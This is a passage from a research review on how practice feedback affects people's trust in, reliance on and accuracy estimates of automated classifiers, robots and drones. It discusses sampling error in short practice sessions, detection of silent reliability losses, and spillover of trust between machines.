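Continued feedback made people follow the classifier more, and with the better classifier it also made them more accurate. It had no significant effect on trust, although the paper's abstract lists trust among the things that feedback increased. Straight after practice, trust averaged 3.35 for the better classifier and 2.53 for the worse one, and people whose feedback then stopped still trusted the better one more 200 trials later. Eighty practice trials were therefore enough for trust to reflect a 20-point difference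 in accuracy, although operators could also have seen some of that difference without feedback, from how often the classifier agreed with them.

The researchers had expected feedback to lower people's confidence in themselves, but it raised it. However, people were rating their confidence in decisions they had just made with the classifier's help, so these ratings don't measure what they thought of their own unaided skill. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because feedback also went with higher accuracy when people used the better classifier. Confidence in unaided decisions, rated after 60 trials without the classifier, was 3.45 with feedback and 3.40 without. Everyone had just finished 60 practice trials with feedback, which may already have corrected as much overconfidence as feedback can.

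The experiment gives little support to the common hypothesis that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Confidence in unaided decisions averaged 3.48, about the same as trust in the better classifier, and people followed that classifier too little. Trust in the worse classifier was clearly lower than confidence, yet people still followed it. Those who trusted their classifier more after practice relied on it more later (*r* = 0.31), but confidence did not predict reliance. The correlation between trust and reliance is ambiguous because it pools the two classifiers. The better one would produce more trust and more reliance even if neither affected the other.

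Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people should have ignored the 70% classifier, since they did better alone. This would be correct if they had to choose between two complete sets of answers. But an operator who weighs both sources on each case can gain from a weaker classifier, provided their errors are independent. After a red signal from the 70% classifier, the odds that a product is faulty rise from even to 7 to 3. In signal detection theory, the best response is to shift the cutoff by the logarithm of these odds divided by the operator's sensitivity:

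ideal shift = ln(7/3) / 1.79 = 0.47

For the 90% classifier, the ideal shift is ln(9) / 1.79 = 1.23. People with continued feedback came close to the ideal shifts on average, shifting by 0.5 and 0.6 for the worse classifier and 1.1 and 1.2 for the better one. People without continued feedback shifted much too little for the better classifier. By this standard, people learned from feedback roughly how much weight to give each classifier. Neither the trust ratings nor a simple comparison of accuracies would show this.

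One problem with this reading is that shifts of that size should have raised accuracy with the worse classifier to about 84%, but it fell to 79%. Perhaps the classifier tended to make mistakes on the same products as the operators. Operators may also have looked less carefully once they had help, or shifted their cutoff erratically between trials. The published averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

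### Confidence that survives feedback

In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, Sieck and Arkes (2005) found that several reasonable kinds of feedback on people's own answers do not remedy their overconfidence. Participants played attorneys predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, described by age, party, drinking, religious attendance and views on premarital sex. For each juror, participants gave an answer and a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. They could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, and knew that the equation had been right for 77% of the people used to build it.

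Participants received feedback only in the first block of cases, and the results come from the second block, which had no feedback. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The table leaves out participants in the second experiment who were also told to monitor themselves.

| Experiment | Feedback in the first block | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
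| First | None | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| First | Right answer after each case | 76% | 65% | 11 |
| Second | Right answer after each case | 74% | 67% | 7 |
| Second | The same, plus a graph of confidence and accuracy | 73% | 67% | 6 |
| Third | None | 74% | 64% | 10 |
| Third | A graph, plus questions about it from memory | 74% | 68% | 6 |

Seeing the right answer after each of 120 cases made almost no difference to participants' overconfidence, and neither did a graph that showed their average confidence next to their actual score. Overconfidence fell significantly only when participants saw the graph and then had to enter from memory their score, their average confidence, and how far and in which direction they should adjust that confidence. The computer did not let them continue until every entry was correct.

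Even then, confidence in the second block was the same as in the group without feedback. The gap narrowed because people used the equation more, which raised their accuracy. They opened it on 68% of cases instead of 48%, and their answers matched it on 87% instead of 78%. Sieck and Arkes argue that the feedback lowered people's opinion of their own judgment, but that their ratings rose again because they saw the equation's confidence, which averaged about 75%. In a separate check without the equation, confidence after the same feedback was 71.1% instead of 74.6%. This supports their account, although the drop was significant only on a one-sided test and left people about 13 points overconfident. Answering detailed questions about their mistakes might also make people more willing to look for help, whether or not it changes their confidence.

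The final questions of the first experiment come closer to the comparison an operator has to make. Participants who had access to the equation recalled the cases where they believed their answer had differed from the equation's. One of the two had to be right in each case, so they divided 100% between themselves and the equation to estimate how often each had been right. Those who had received no feedback gave themselves 61%, and those who had received it gave themselves 49%. Participants in both groups had actually been right in only about a quarter of these cases. Feedback after each case thus reduced participants' overestimate of themselves by 12 points, to about 24 points.

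The shift did not lead to more use of the equation. People with feedback opened it on 30% of cases and those without on 43%, but the difference was not significant. Because participants rarely opened it, they often had to guess where it had disagreed with them, so the question tested general impressions more than memory.

Sieck and Arkes suggest why feedback affects overall estimates more easily than confidence in single cases. A person who reads that a juror is devout and doesn't drink can easily think of a reason to expect a particular answer from that juror, and a mediocre average score does not refute that reason. Such reasons don't have the same influence when the person looks back over a whole series. An operator might similarly accept a score of 65% and still feel 90% sure about the slide on the screen. Since operators usually decide slide by slide, an accurate estimate of their own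 overall accuracy may have little influence on each decision.

Participants' use of the equation could also change without a detectable change in their confidence. Every 40 cases, some participants in the second experiment had to consider whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. They later opened it on about 44% of cases, compared with 28% for the others, but were just as overconfident. The question gave them a reason to consult the equation often in the first block, though they did not have to, and familiarity alone may have made them more willing to use it.

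### Separate scores for easy and hard cases

Overall scores for the operator and the classifier also don't show in which cases the weaker of the two does better. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, participants knew that an algorithm was right 70% of the time. Later versions of the moving-dots task let them choose when to see its recommendation by pressing a key and waiting one second. In the first of these versions, which had 162 students, some received a summary of their own scores on easy and hard cases after every 80 trials. All of them had received feedback on their own answers in training, but only half had trained on hard cases as well as easy ones.

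Students asked for the recommendation far more often on hard cases. Those who had trained on both easy and hard cases requested it on 40% of hard trials, compared with 30% for those who had trained only on easy cases. Both groups requested it on 8% of easy trials. The additional training did not make people better at hard cases, where they had scored 53%, barely above chance. It probably showed them how badly they did on these cases, which would explain the extra requests, but it also gave them more practice in general.

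The summaries had no overall effect. Among students who had trained on both kinds of case, requests averaged 27% with summaries and 21% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among those who had trained only on easy cases, requests averaged 15% with summaries and 24% without. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that these students used the scores to follow their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. If so, feedback on one's own performance can encourage a person to keep trying alone.

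In the next experiment, the summaries showed all 65 students the algorithm's scores as well as their own. Half of the students also read that the best strategy was to use the algorithm on all hard cases, and learned after each block how much better they would have done that way. They requested the algorithm on 56% of hard trials and the others on 47%, but the difference was not significant. Students requested the algorithm more often than in the earlier experiment, but the payment scheme had also changed, and there was no comparison group without the algorithm's scores.

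Participants may have requested some recommendations on easy trials to test the algorithm. Someone who is right on 95% of easy cases can check a recommendation against their own answer, without feedback from the experimenter. These checks can be used to estimate the algorithm's accuracy on hard cases only if it is equally accurate on easy and hard cases, as it was here.

### Which estimate changed

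The table sets out what these experiments show about each belief. A change in use is not listed as a change in belief.

| Feedback | Belief about the classifier | Belief about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| On the classifier's performance (Sarter and Lu) | Perceived reliability adjusted sooner than with feedback on the operator; no effect on trust | No clear evidence |
| Right answer after each case (Sieck and Arkes) | Share of disagreements credited to the equation rose from 39% to 51% | Share credited to oneself fell from 61% to 49%; confidence in single cases did not change |
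| Graph of one's own record, with questions (Sieck and Arkes) | No significant change in the share of disagreements credited to the equation | Confidence fell by 3.5 points when no equation was available |
| On decisions made with the classifier's help (Wiczorek and Meyer) | No effect on trust | Confidence rose, but in aided decisions |
| On one's own predictions, the formula's or both (Thiele and colleagues) | Not measured after feedback | Not measured |
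| Summaries of one's own scores (Liang and colleagues) | Conclusions rest on requests | Conclusions rest on requests |

In all three of their experiments, Sieck and Arkes directly measured how participants compared themselves with the equation. Only the 12-point shift in the second row was significant. Participants had to make the two shares add up to 100%, so we can't tell whether the shift came from a lower opinion of themselves or a higher opinion of the equation.

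## What a limited set of practice trials cannot show

Practice feedback covers only a sample of the cases a classifier will be used on. An operator who remembers all the results and reasons correctly about them can still end up with a false belief about the classifier's accuracy, because the sample was small, the later cases were different, or the classifier changed.

### How much depends on chance

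Suppose a classifier errs at random on 10% of cases. The chance that it makes no errors in *n* trials is 0.9 to the power *n*, so about 12% of operators would finish a 20-trial practice session without seeing an error. About 13% would see at least four errors, which corresponds to an accuracy of 80% or less. Only 29% would see exactly two errors, the number that matches the true rate.

The standard error, the typical distance between the observed error rate and the true rate *e*, is:

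standard error = √(*e*(1 − *e*) / *n*)

| Practice trials | Chance of seeing no error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.2 points |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 3.0 points |
| 200 | less than 0.01% | 2.1 points |
| 800 | less than 0.01% | 1.1 points |

Halving the standard error of an accuracy estimate takes four times as many trials. A classifier that errs on 14% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so 20 straight successes do not rule out an error rate that high. After 200 straight successes, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 1.5%.

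Feedback after each trial and a final total share this limit because both describe the same cases. A total of "0 errors in 20" describes practice exactly, but it provides no more evidence about the next 200 cases than 20 separate messages that the classifier was right. The total only removes mistakes of memory and counting. After 20 trials, the accuracy calculated from a total is about as far from the classifier's true accuracy as the long-run estimate of an operator who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, so the form of the feedback should matter less in short practice sessions than in long ones.

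Chance affects the comparison between operator and classifier too. If an operator is right on 80% of slides and a classifier on 90%, and their errors are independent, the operator does at least as well as the classifier in a quarter of all 20-trial sessions. Even complete and accurate feedback from those sessions would give the operator no reason to prefer the classifier, and in about half of them it would show the operator scoring higher. With 200 trials, the operator does at least as well in about 0.3% of sessions.

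Laboratory results can hide this problem. Experimenters often fix the number of errors in advance, so that every participant with a 90% accurate classifier sees errors on exactly 10% of trials. Nobody can arrange this outside the laboratory when the classifier's accuracy is unknown. Experimenters who leave errors to chance have to decide whether to judge estimates against the classifier's true accuracy or the accuracy each participant observed. If a 90% accurate classifier gets 17 of 20 practice trials right, an operator who estimates 85% is 5 points below the true accuracy but exactly matches the observed accuracy.

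### Rare targets and rare errors

A long practice session can still include few chances to observe a particular kind of error. A classifier can miss a target only when there is one, so if one case in ten is a target, 200 trials contain only about 20 chances to observe a miss. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other cases. The standard error is then 2.2 percentage points for the observed false alarm rate, which is based on about 180 cases, but 6.7 points for the observed miss rate. If only one case in a hundred is a target, there is a 13% chance that 200 trials contain no targets.

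Trainers can solve this by adding targets to the practice set, but then the overall accuracy in practice no longer matches the accuracy at work. A classifier that misses 30% of targets and raises false alarms on 5% of other cases errs on 17.5% of cases in a practice set where half are targets, but on only 7.5% at work if one case in ten is a target. An operator who learned the practice figure exactly would underestimate the classifier's accuracy at work by 10 points, and more practice on the same mix would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure. Reporting the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately avoids the problem if operators also know how common targets are at work, although few people can combine these figures without help, as the airport example showed.

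Errors can also be rare because the classifier is very good. If it errs once in 1,000 cases, 82% of operators will see no error in 200 trials. If it errs once in 10,000, 98% will see none. Most operators therefore cannot tell the two classifiers apart, though one fails ten times as often. A 2021 presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, borrows the term "black swan" for a very rare event that users of automation do not think will happen, at least to them. One of its examples is a Tesla crash in which automation failed someone who had never experienced such a failure. Trainers can stage such a failure so that operators learn to recognize it, but operators cannot learn from a staged failure how often real ones occur.

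When errors are rare, small samples also make a classifier look more accurate than it is to most people. If a classifier errs on 2% of cases, two thirds of operators see no error in 20 trials, while the other third see an error rate of at least 5%. The average observed error rate across all operators is still 2%. Someone who had been told the classifier was "98% accurate" would expect occasional errors. This could contribute to the difference between learning by description and by experience, which Chen et al. set out to examine with warnings about phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal information.

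### More exposure and different kinds of error

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) addresses the amount of practice most directly. The study varied how much exposure people had to a decision support system and how salient its errors were. It assessed their estimates of the system's accuracy for calibration and for sensitivity, the ability to tell better systems from worse ones.

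Sensitivity and calibration are worth measuring separately because more exposure does not necessarily improve both. Chance limits sensitivity in small samples. If operators see 20 trials with each of two classifiers, one right on 80% of cases and the other on 90%, the worse one will make no more errors than the better one a quarter of the time. Longer exposure nearly eliminates this problem, but it improves calibration only to the extent that chance caused the error in operators' estimates. If operators consistently give failures too much weight, for example, more trials will make their estimates more alike without bringing them closer to the classifier's true accuracy.

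The warehouse experiments, which lasted two and four days, show that a false belief can persist despite much exposure. Participants who had been told to expect 60% accuracy underestimated the automation throughout, while those told 90% judged its reliability about correctly after the first day. The experiments varied what participants heard beforehand but not the feedback they received, so better feedback might have corrected the low estimates sooner.

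When practice contains only a few errors, it also matters which errors they are. The evidence that mistakes on easy cases are especially harmful came mostly from measures of trust and disagreement, but two other studies, both summarized in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), measured beliefs about accuracy. Papenmeier and coworkers found that people viewed a predictive model as less accurate when its errors fell on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Raux and Dreyfuss similarly found that people estimated accuracy to be lower after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task.

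Operators can also be misled by which slides the errors happen to fall on. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of easy slides and 10% of hard ones, and a practice session contains ten of each. About 35% of operators will see no errors on the easy slides. Two operators can see the same total, say two errors in 20, and form different beliefs about the classifier's accuracy because only one of them saw it miss a soldier in plain view.

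In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated the performance of an AI system whose misses were classed as plausible or implausible and occurred in two to ten images. Ratings were lower when more images contained misses, but the kind of miss had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.66, against 0.44 for the number of images). Participants rating performance may reasonably have thought that some misses were worse than others, so the ratings do not show that they miscounted.

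### Trust when accuracy changes

Even long practice cannot reveal a change in the classifier's accuracy that happens afterwards. For example, a camera lens may get dirty, the season may change the color of the ground, or developers may install a new version of the software. Operators who still receive feedback can in principle follow the change, although the vessel experiments showed that their estimates lag behind it. If feedback ends with practice, operators have to notice the change in some other way.

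Three related experiments with the orange and blue images show how trust responds to changes in the aid's accuracy. In each, accuracy rose or fell between 50% and 100% over six blocks of 50 trials, depending on the group. The earliest, by Rittenberg and coworkers (2024), had 98 participants and gave no feedback, according to Holland and colleagues.

| Experiment | Feedback | When the aid gave its answer | Trust in the improving aid | Trust in the deteriorating aid |
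|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and coworkers | None | Before the image | Fell steadily | High at first, then fell after a delay |
| Holland and colleagues | None | After the participant's first answer | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Holland and Neyedli | True answer after every trial | After the image, before the participant's answer | No detectable change | No detectable change, but higher than in the other group |

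Trust fell as the aid improved, which is the strangest result. Participants who judged the aid by how often it agreed with them would have come to trust it more, if only slowly, because an operator who is right on 70% of images would agree with it on 50% of trials at the start and 70% at the end. The poor start may have led participants to dismiss the aid. An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, and people who had concluded this had little reason to keep checking it. Rittenberg and coworkers ran a second experiment, with 49 people, in which the aid began at 70% accuracy and reached 100% by the fourth block. In that experiment, trust rose over the first four blocks and leveled off.

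Participants in these experiments were told that the aid's accuracy could vary with soil or environmental conditions, and before each block they were told that they were moving to a new site. Operators whose classifier becomes less accurate without these warnings would have even less reason to reconsider their opinion of it.

Feedback after every trial did not solve the problem in Holland and Neyedli's experiment. The 80 participants were recruited online and paid according to their accuracy. Those who began with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout, but neither group's trust changed detectably when the aid's accuracy changed by 50 points. Self-confidence did not change either.

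Slow learning cannot explain this result if trust ratings reflect estimated accuracy. The table compares how accurate two kinds of learner would estimate the classifier to be at the end of the first and last blocks if they used the feedback. The second starts with a correct estimate.

| | Improving aid, first block | Improving aid, last block | Deteriorating aid, first block | Deteriorating aid, last block |
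|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Counts every trial equally | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.03 | 50% | 97% | 100% | 53% |

Even the learner who weights old and new trials equally would change the estimate by 25 points, and the two groups would end with the same estimate. The participants' trust showed neither pattern. Either they made little use of the feedback after forming a first impression, or their ratings reflected something other than a belief about accuracy. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because participants were never asked to estimate the classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

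A third possibility is that trust changed somewhat but the test did not detect it. Holland and Neyedli report 452 degrees of freedom for the difference between groups, but two groups with 80 people in total allow at most 78. The analysis seems to have treated one person's ratings in different blocks as ratings from different people. This makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. It also makes changes within people harder to detect, because lasting differences between people count as random variation.

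Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilized trust, since trust had fallen in both groups of the earliest experiment, which gave no feedback. (One sentence in their discussion can be read as reporting a fall in their own experiment, but their results show none.) Trust was just as flat in the middle experiment, which also gave no feedback, so this explanation is doubtful. The three experiments also differ in when the aid gave its answer and partly in how researchers recruited participants. None of them randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which would be necessary to isolate its effect.

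Participants' scores, unlike their trust, followed the aid's accuracy. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people kept relying on it. But it does not show that they noticed any change. Suppose a participant copies the aid on a fixed share *c* of trials and is right on a share *h* of the others:

score = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

A participant who copies the aid on half the trials (*c* = 0.5) and is right on 70% of the others (*h* = 0.7) scores 60% when the aid's accuracy *a* is 50% and 85% when it is 100%. The score rises by 25 points even though the participant's behavior has not changed. The link between scores and accuracy was stronger in the group that began with the accurate aid. If this formula holds, that group copied the aid more often, which fits its higher trust.

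Trust comes to match accuracy in some other tasks, as it did in the memory task of Yang and colleagues. Yu et al. (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision support system started at different levels but came to approximate the system's accuracy after a series of interactions. In *Do I Trust a Machine?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, users in a simulated quality-monitoring task perceived the system's accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to it. The flat ratings in the color task therefore do not reflect a general rule about trust, but they show that a 50-point change in accuracy and the right answer after every trial are not always enough to change people's trust.

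### How large a loss people notice

Trust ratings measure whether operators' attitudes change, but a supervisor may care more about whether operators would report a problem. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, using data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each of the 12 scenarios began with 60 training trials, or up to 100 if needed, in which the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. In the next 100 trials, its accuracy either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, without any announcement. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its accuracy had permanently declined.

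Tan and colleagues calculated how large a loss would lead half of the participants to report a failure within a given number of trials. Within 40 trials, it took a loss of about 10 points whatever the original accuracy. Within 100 trials, it took 4.6 points for the aid that had been right 90% of the time and 2.5 points for the 75% aid. (Their estimates for the first 20 trials, 16 and 18 points, go well beyond the largest loss they tested.)

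Many participants reported a failure when nothing had changed, so the low threshold of 2.5 points does not by itself show that they were vigilant. The next table gives the chance, calculated from the published model, that a typical participant had pressed the button. For comparison, the last column gives the results for an imaginary observer who knows the original accuracy, counts errors exactly and reports a failure after 100 trials if there were at least 15 errors with the 90% aid or 28 with the 75% aid. With these cutoffs, the observer makes about as many false reports as the participants did.

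| Accuracy in training | Loss afterwards | Reported within 40 trials | Reported within 100 trials | Exact counter, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| 90% | 5 points | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 10 points | 53% | 94% | 92% |
| 75% | None | 7% | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 5 points | 21% | 68% | 70% |
| 75% | 10 points | 49% | 91% | 94% |

The typical participant did about as well as the exact counter. This comparison suggests that people overlooked small losses because 100 trials contain too little evidence, not because they were inattentive. However, the counter's figures are valid only if errors occurred at random. If the experimenters instead fixed the number of errors in each scenario, an exact count would have revealed every loss, and the participants fell well short of what was possible. Participants could also press the button at any time, which gave them more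 opportunities for false reports. They also had to learn the original accuracy from a short training phase.

The threshold was lower for the 75% aid largely because participants were readier to report a failure. They were better at telling a loss from no loss with the 90% aid, as expected, because an accurate classifier's error count varies less by chance. But they were less ready to call a small loss a failure with that aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that high accuracy in training creates a strong expectation, so operators dismiss early errors as bad luck. Chance explains part of the gap in false reports. Someone who reported a failure whenever there were at least four more errors than expected in 100 trials would do so wrongly 12% of the time with the 90% aid and 21% with the 75% aid. The actual rates were 9% and 31%, a wider gap, so participants also seem to have required more evidence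 before reporting a failure of the 90% aid.

Individuals varied widely around the typical figures. With the 75% aid and no loss, the chance of pressing the button within 100 trials was 75% for someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to report, and 6% for someone one standard deviation less inclined.

In these reports, participants judged that the aid's accuracy had declined but did not estimate how accurate it was. The paper also does not specify whether participants learned the true state after each trial, so the results cannot show how much feedback helps. Participants knew to watch for a decline, and one occurred in two thirds of the scenarios. Operators who expect a classifier to stay as accurate as it was during practice would probably take longer to report a decline.

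Tan and colleagues recommend that interfaces summarize a classifier's recent performance. If errors come at random, a summary of the same 100 trials would barely improve on the typical participant's judgment, though it could make operators more consistent with each other. Detecting a 5-point drop in accuracy with few false reports requires a longer record. One operator can build that record only slowly, but several operators using the same classifier could pool their results.

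## Feedback studies with robots and drones

Many robots and drones classify objects before acting on them, for example by deciding which bin a part belongs in or whether a vehicle is hostile. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with such a machine in which some people received feedback after each of its decisions, others received only a total, and everyone then estimated its error rate. In the most similar experiments, the same people received both accuracy figures and trial-level feedback, or everyone watched the robot succeed and fail. Most measured trust, bets or choices, so they provide little direct evidence about how accurate people thought the machines were.

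These studies show how judging a robot differs from judging a classifier on a screen. Operators see how a robot moves as well as what it decides, its mistakes have physical effects, and one person may have to judge several machines at once.

### Four drones, one of them faulty

*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports an experiment in which people supervised four simulated drones. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report to the US Air Force, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The drones flew to their targets without help, and software labeled each target as enemy or friendly. Participants could check a photograph of the target for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without checking. For some of the 161 students, the labels were always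 correct for all four drones. For the others, the labels were correct 70% of the time for one drone and always correct for the other three.

Before the session, the researchers told the informed participants how accurate each drone was, and during it they gave them feedback after each response. The uninformed participants received neither. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figures from that of the feedback.

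The main question was whether people judge each drone separately or treat the four as one system. When one drone was faulty, the four averaged 92.5% accuracy. Someone who applied that average to every drone would overestimate the faulty one by 22.5 points and underestimate each of the others by 7.5.

Uninformed participants came close to this pattern in their trust ratings. Shaw reports that when one drone was faulty, they trusted all four about equally and checked each drone's photographs about equally often. Informed participants trusted the faulty drone less than the others, though this did little to improve their accuracy in identifying targets. Walliser and colleagues, however, report that even informed participants who had a faulty drone rated the perfect ones as less trustworthy, checked more photographs, spent longer on them and made more mistakes, presumably compared with people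 whose drones were all perfect. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can know which drone is faulty and still trust the others less than they would if all four were perfect.

Some spillover was reasonable for uninformed participants, because if four drones run the same software, an error by one is evidence about the rest. This reasoning is weaker for informed participants, who had heard that three of the drones were always right and then received feedback that agreed with this. Shaw proposes comparing four identical drones with four different ones, which would show how much of the spillover depends on the drones' similarity.

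An overall total can make the problem worse when an operator has several machines. If four drones each classified ten targets and one drone made all three errors, "3 errors in 40" would be correct but would not show that the errors came from a single drone. The operator would need a separate total for each drone, or feedback after each trial that identified the drone responsible.

Experienced operators may be better at judging machines individually. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which pilots monitored four simulated drones and selected one to strike a ground target. An unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust in the reliable ones. But the pilots also had to look for errors and report unusual behavior, which gave them a reason to judge each drone separately, so the result may be due as much to the task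 as to their experience.

### Two robots of unequal accuracy

Spillover can also help a poor classifier. In a doctoral thesis, *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had people watch video from two ground robots searching an office building after a terrorist attack. Each clip showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. An automated teammate for each feed recommended an answer, and the participant made the final decision. Each teammate was right on either 75% or 95% of its 60 clips. Some people had two weak teammates, some had two strong ones and some had one of each, with about 98 people in each group.

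Participants practiced on eight pairs of clips, the last four with recommendations that were always right, so practice did not prepare them for these error rates. The experimenter warned them that practice did not reflect their future teammates' recommendations, but even those who believed the warning could not learn from it how often to expect errors. The thesis mentions no feedback on correctness during the main task, so participants had to judge the recommendations against what they could see.

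Afterwards, they rated their trust in each teammate on a nine-point scale.

| Teammate's accuracy | Trust when the other was equally accurate | Trust when the other had the opposite accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.59 | 6.03 |
| 95% | 7.07 | 6.84 |

People trusted the weak teammate 0.44 points more when it worked beside a strong one, a significant rise on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04). Trust in the strong teammate fell by 0.23 points when it worked beside a weak one, which could easily be chance. Ross did not test whether the two shifts differed in size, so these results don't show that a teammate can raise trust but not lower it. Together, the shifts roughly halved the gap in trust between a weak and a strong teammate, from 1.5 points to 0.8.

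Ross also asked how reliable people thought each teammate was, again on a nine-point scale. According to the thesis's summary, the companion's reliability affected these ratings too. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that one machine's performance can change what people believe about another's.

Ross told some participants that their teammates were two robots of the same type, others that they were two different robots, and others that they were two students. The recommendations followed the same accuracy schedules in each case. If trust spilled over between teammates only because people assume that similar machines share faults, the effect should have been smallest with the students. Instead, trust in the weaker "student" rose from 5.40 to 6.30 when the other was more accurate. However, trust in the stronger "student" was also higher in the mixed pair, though not significantly,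 so the 33 people in this group may have given more generous ratings overall.

People were also less likely to agree with a supposed student than with a robot after the same obvious error, whereas the perfect automation schema predicts that they would be less likely to agree with the robot.

Ross measured reliance as agreement with the recommendations, which can rise without any change in belief. In an earlier experiment with a single automated aid, the aid's accuracy correlated at 0.66 with agreement but only 0.29 with trust. People working alone were right on about 82% of clips. If they ignored the aid completely and their errors were independent of its errors, they would still give the same correct answer as a 95% accurate aid on 78% of clips and as a 75% accurate aid on 62%. Much of the correlation with agreement could therefore arise without anyone adjusting how they used the aid.

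### Watching a robot sort objects

A robot that physically sorts objects can provide feedback after every trial without an on-screen message. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm pick colored objects from a conveyor belt and put them into two colored bins. Each pick took four seconds, and the students could see where the object went.

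The robot sorted 25%, 50% or 75% of objects correctly. Participants watched it for as long as they liked and pressed a button when they felt they understood its accuracy. The accuracy then rose, fell or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change and once more when they felt confident about the new level, then reported whether the accuracy had gone up or down. At each step they could answer that nothing had changed. Everyone went through 27 such rounds, mixed with ten others at random accuracy levels to stop participants from learning the three values. The robot's appearance, sounds and movements varied so that each round would seem to involve a new robot.

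People typically decided after five to seven picks. They took about as long to judge a change of 50 points as a change of 25 points or no change. The median time between noticing a change and claiming to understand it was 3.6 seconds, less than the length of one pick. Participants were told to wait until they were confident, so they evidently felt sure on very little evidence.

Furuya and colleagues compare participants with an observer who counts successes. If the robot's accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, an observer who reports a rise after at least four successes in six picks is right 83% of the time, while participants were right 50%. But this observer already knows that the original accuracy was 50%. The same rule would wrongly report a rise in 34% of rounds where the accuracy stayed at 50%.

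A fairer comparison is with someone who has to learn the original accuracy by watching. The next table assumes that this person sees six picks before the possible change and six after, and counts both perfectly. The researchers did not measure how long participants watched before the change, so the six earlier picks are an assumption.

| Change in accuracy | Participants right | Perfect counter who reports any difference | Perfect counter who ignores differences of one |
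|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 25% | 66% |
| 25 points | 48% | 74% | 51% |
| 50 points | 67% | 95% | 84% |

Over all 27 rounds, participants were right 48% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, and the two counters were right 62% or 63% of the time. Most of the participants' mistakes were therefore unavoidable with so few picks, but participants would also have done better by counting exactly. In the smartphone inspection task, by contrast, people did about as well as an exact counter after at least 60 training trials with the original accuracy.

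Participants who watched for longer were more often right. Watching longer probably helped, but these participants may also have been more careful observers. The experiment shows that seeing every outcome does not guarantee an accurate belief. How much visible outcomes help remains unknown, because every participant saw them and reported only the direction of a change, without estimating the accuracy itself.

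Physical sorting could also provide a total error count. If the objects stay in the bins, someone can count the misplaced ones after 100 picks without having watched the sorting. An experimenter could therefore compare the two kinds of feedback by letting one group watch the arm and another inspect only the bins.

### When the robot's movements mislead

People can see what a robot does and still misjudge whether it did the right thing. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle into the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers measured perceived reliability on a scale from −5 to 5 by counting this rating as positive for a bet on the robot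 and negative for a bet on the coin.

The table shows how much this score changed from the first bet, made before any video, to the second.

| What the first video showed | Change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| The robot pushes the bottle and cannot pick it up | −3.4 |
| It freezes for 15 seconds, then returns to its resting position | −2.5 |
| It puts a marker into a mug | −1.7 |
| It puts a stapler into the trash | −0.7 |
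| It puts a reusable thermos into the trash | +0.2 |
| It puts the bottle into the trash | +1.3 |

Clumsy or frozen movements did more damage than smooth handling of the wrong object. These averages are imprecise because each video had only about 30 participants, and the difference among the five failures narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after correction for multiple tests (*q* = 0.068). However, one clear cause is that 42% of participants took the thermos mistake for a success, so the same video could be taken as evidence of either success or failure.

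Participants who had bet on the robot had another clue, since their payout fell by $2 when it failed. Those who had bet on the coin did not learn the robot's result from their payout. An operator who stops using a robot can similarly lose evidence if the robot's mistakes show only when it is used.

Picking the wrong object is the failure most like a classification error, and in this study it was the hardest to recognize. Other failures may have nothing to do with classification. Suppose a robot identifies 95% of objects correctly but drops 10% of them regardless of what they are. It completes 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of its tasks. An operator who judges the classifier by completed tasks will underestimate its accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, although 85.5% is the correct success rate for the robot as a whole. If researchers ask only how "reliable" a robot is, they cannot tell whether people are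 rating the classifier or the whole robot.

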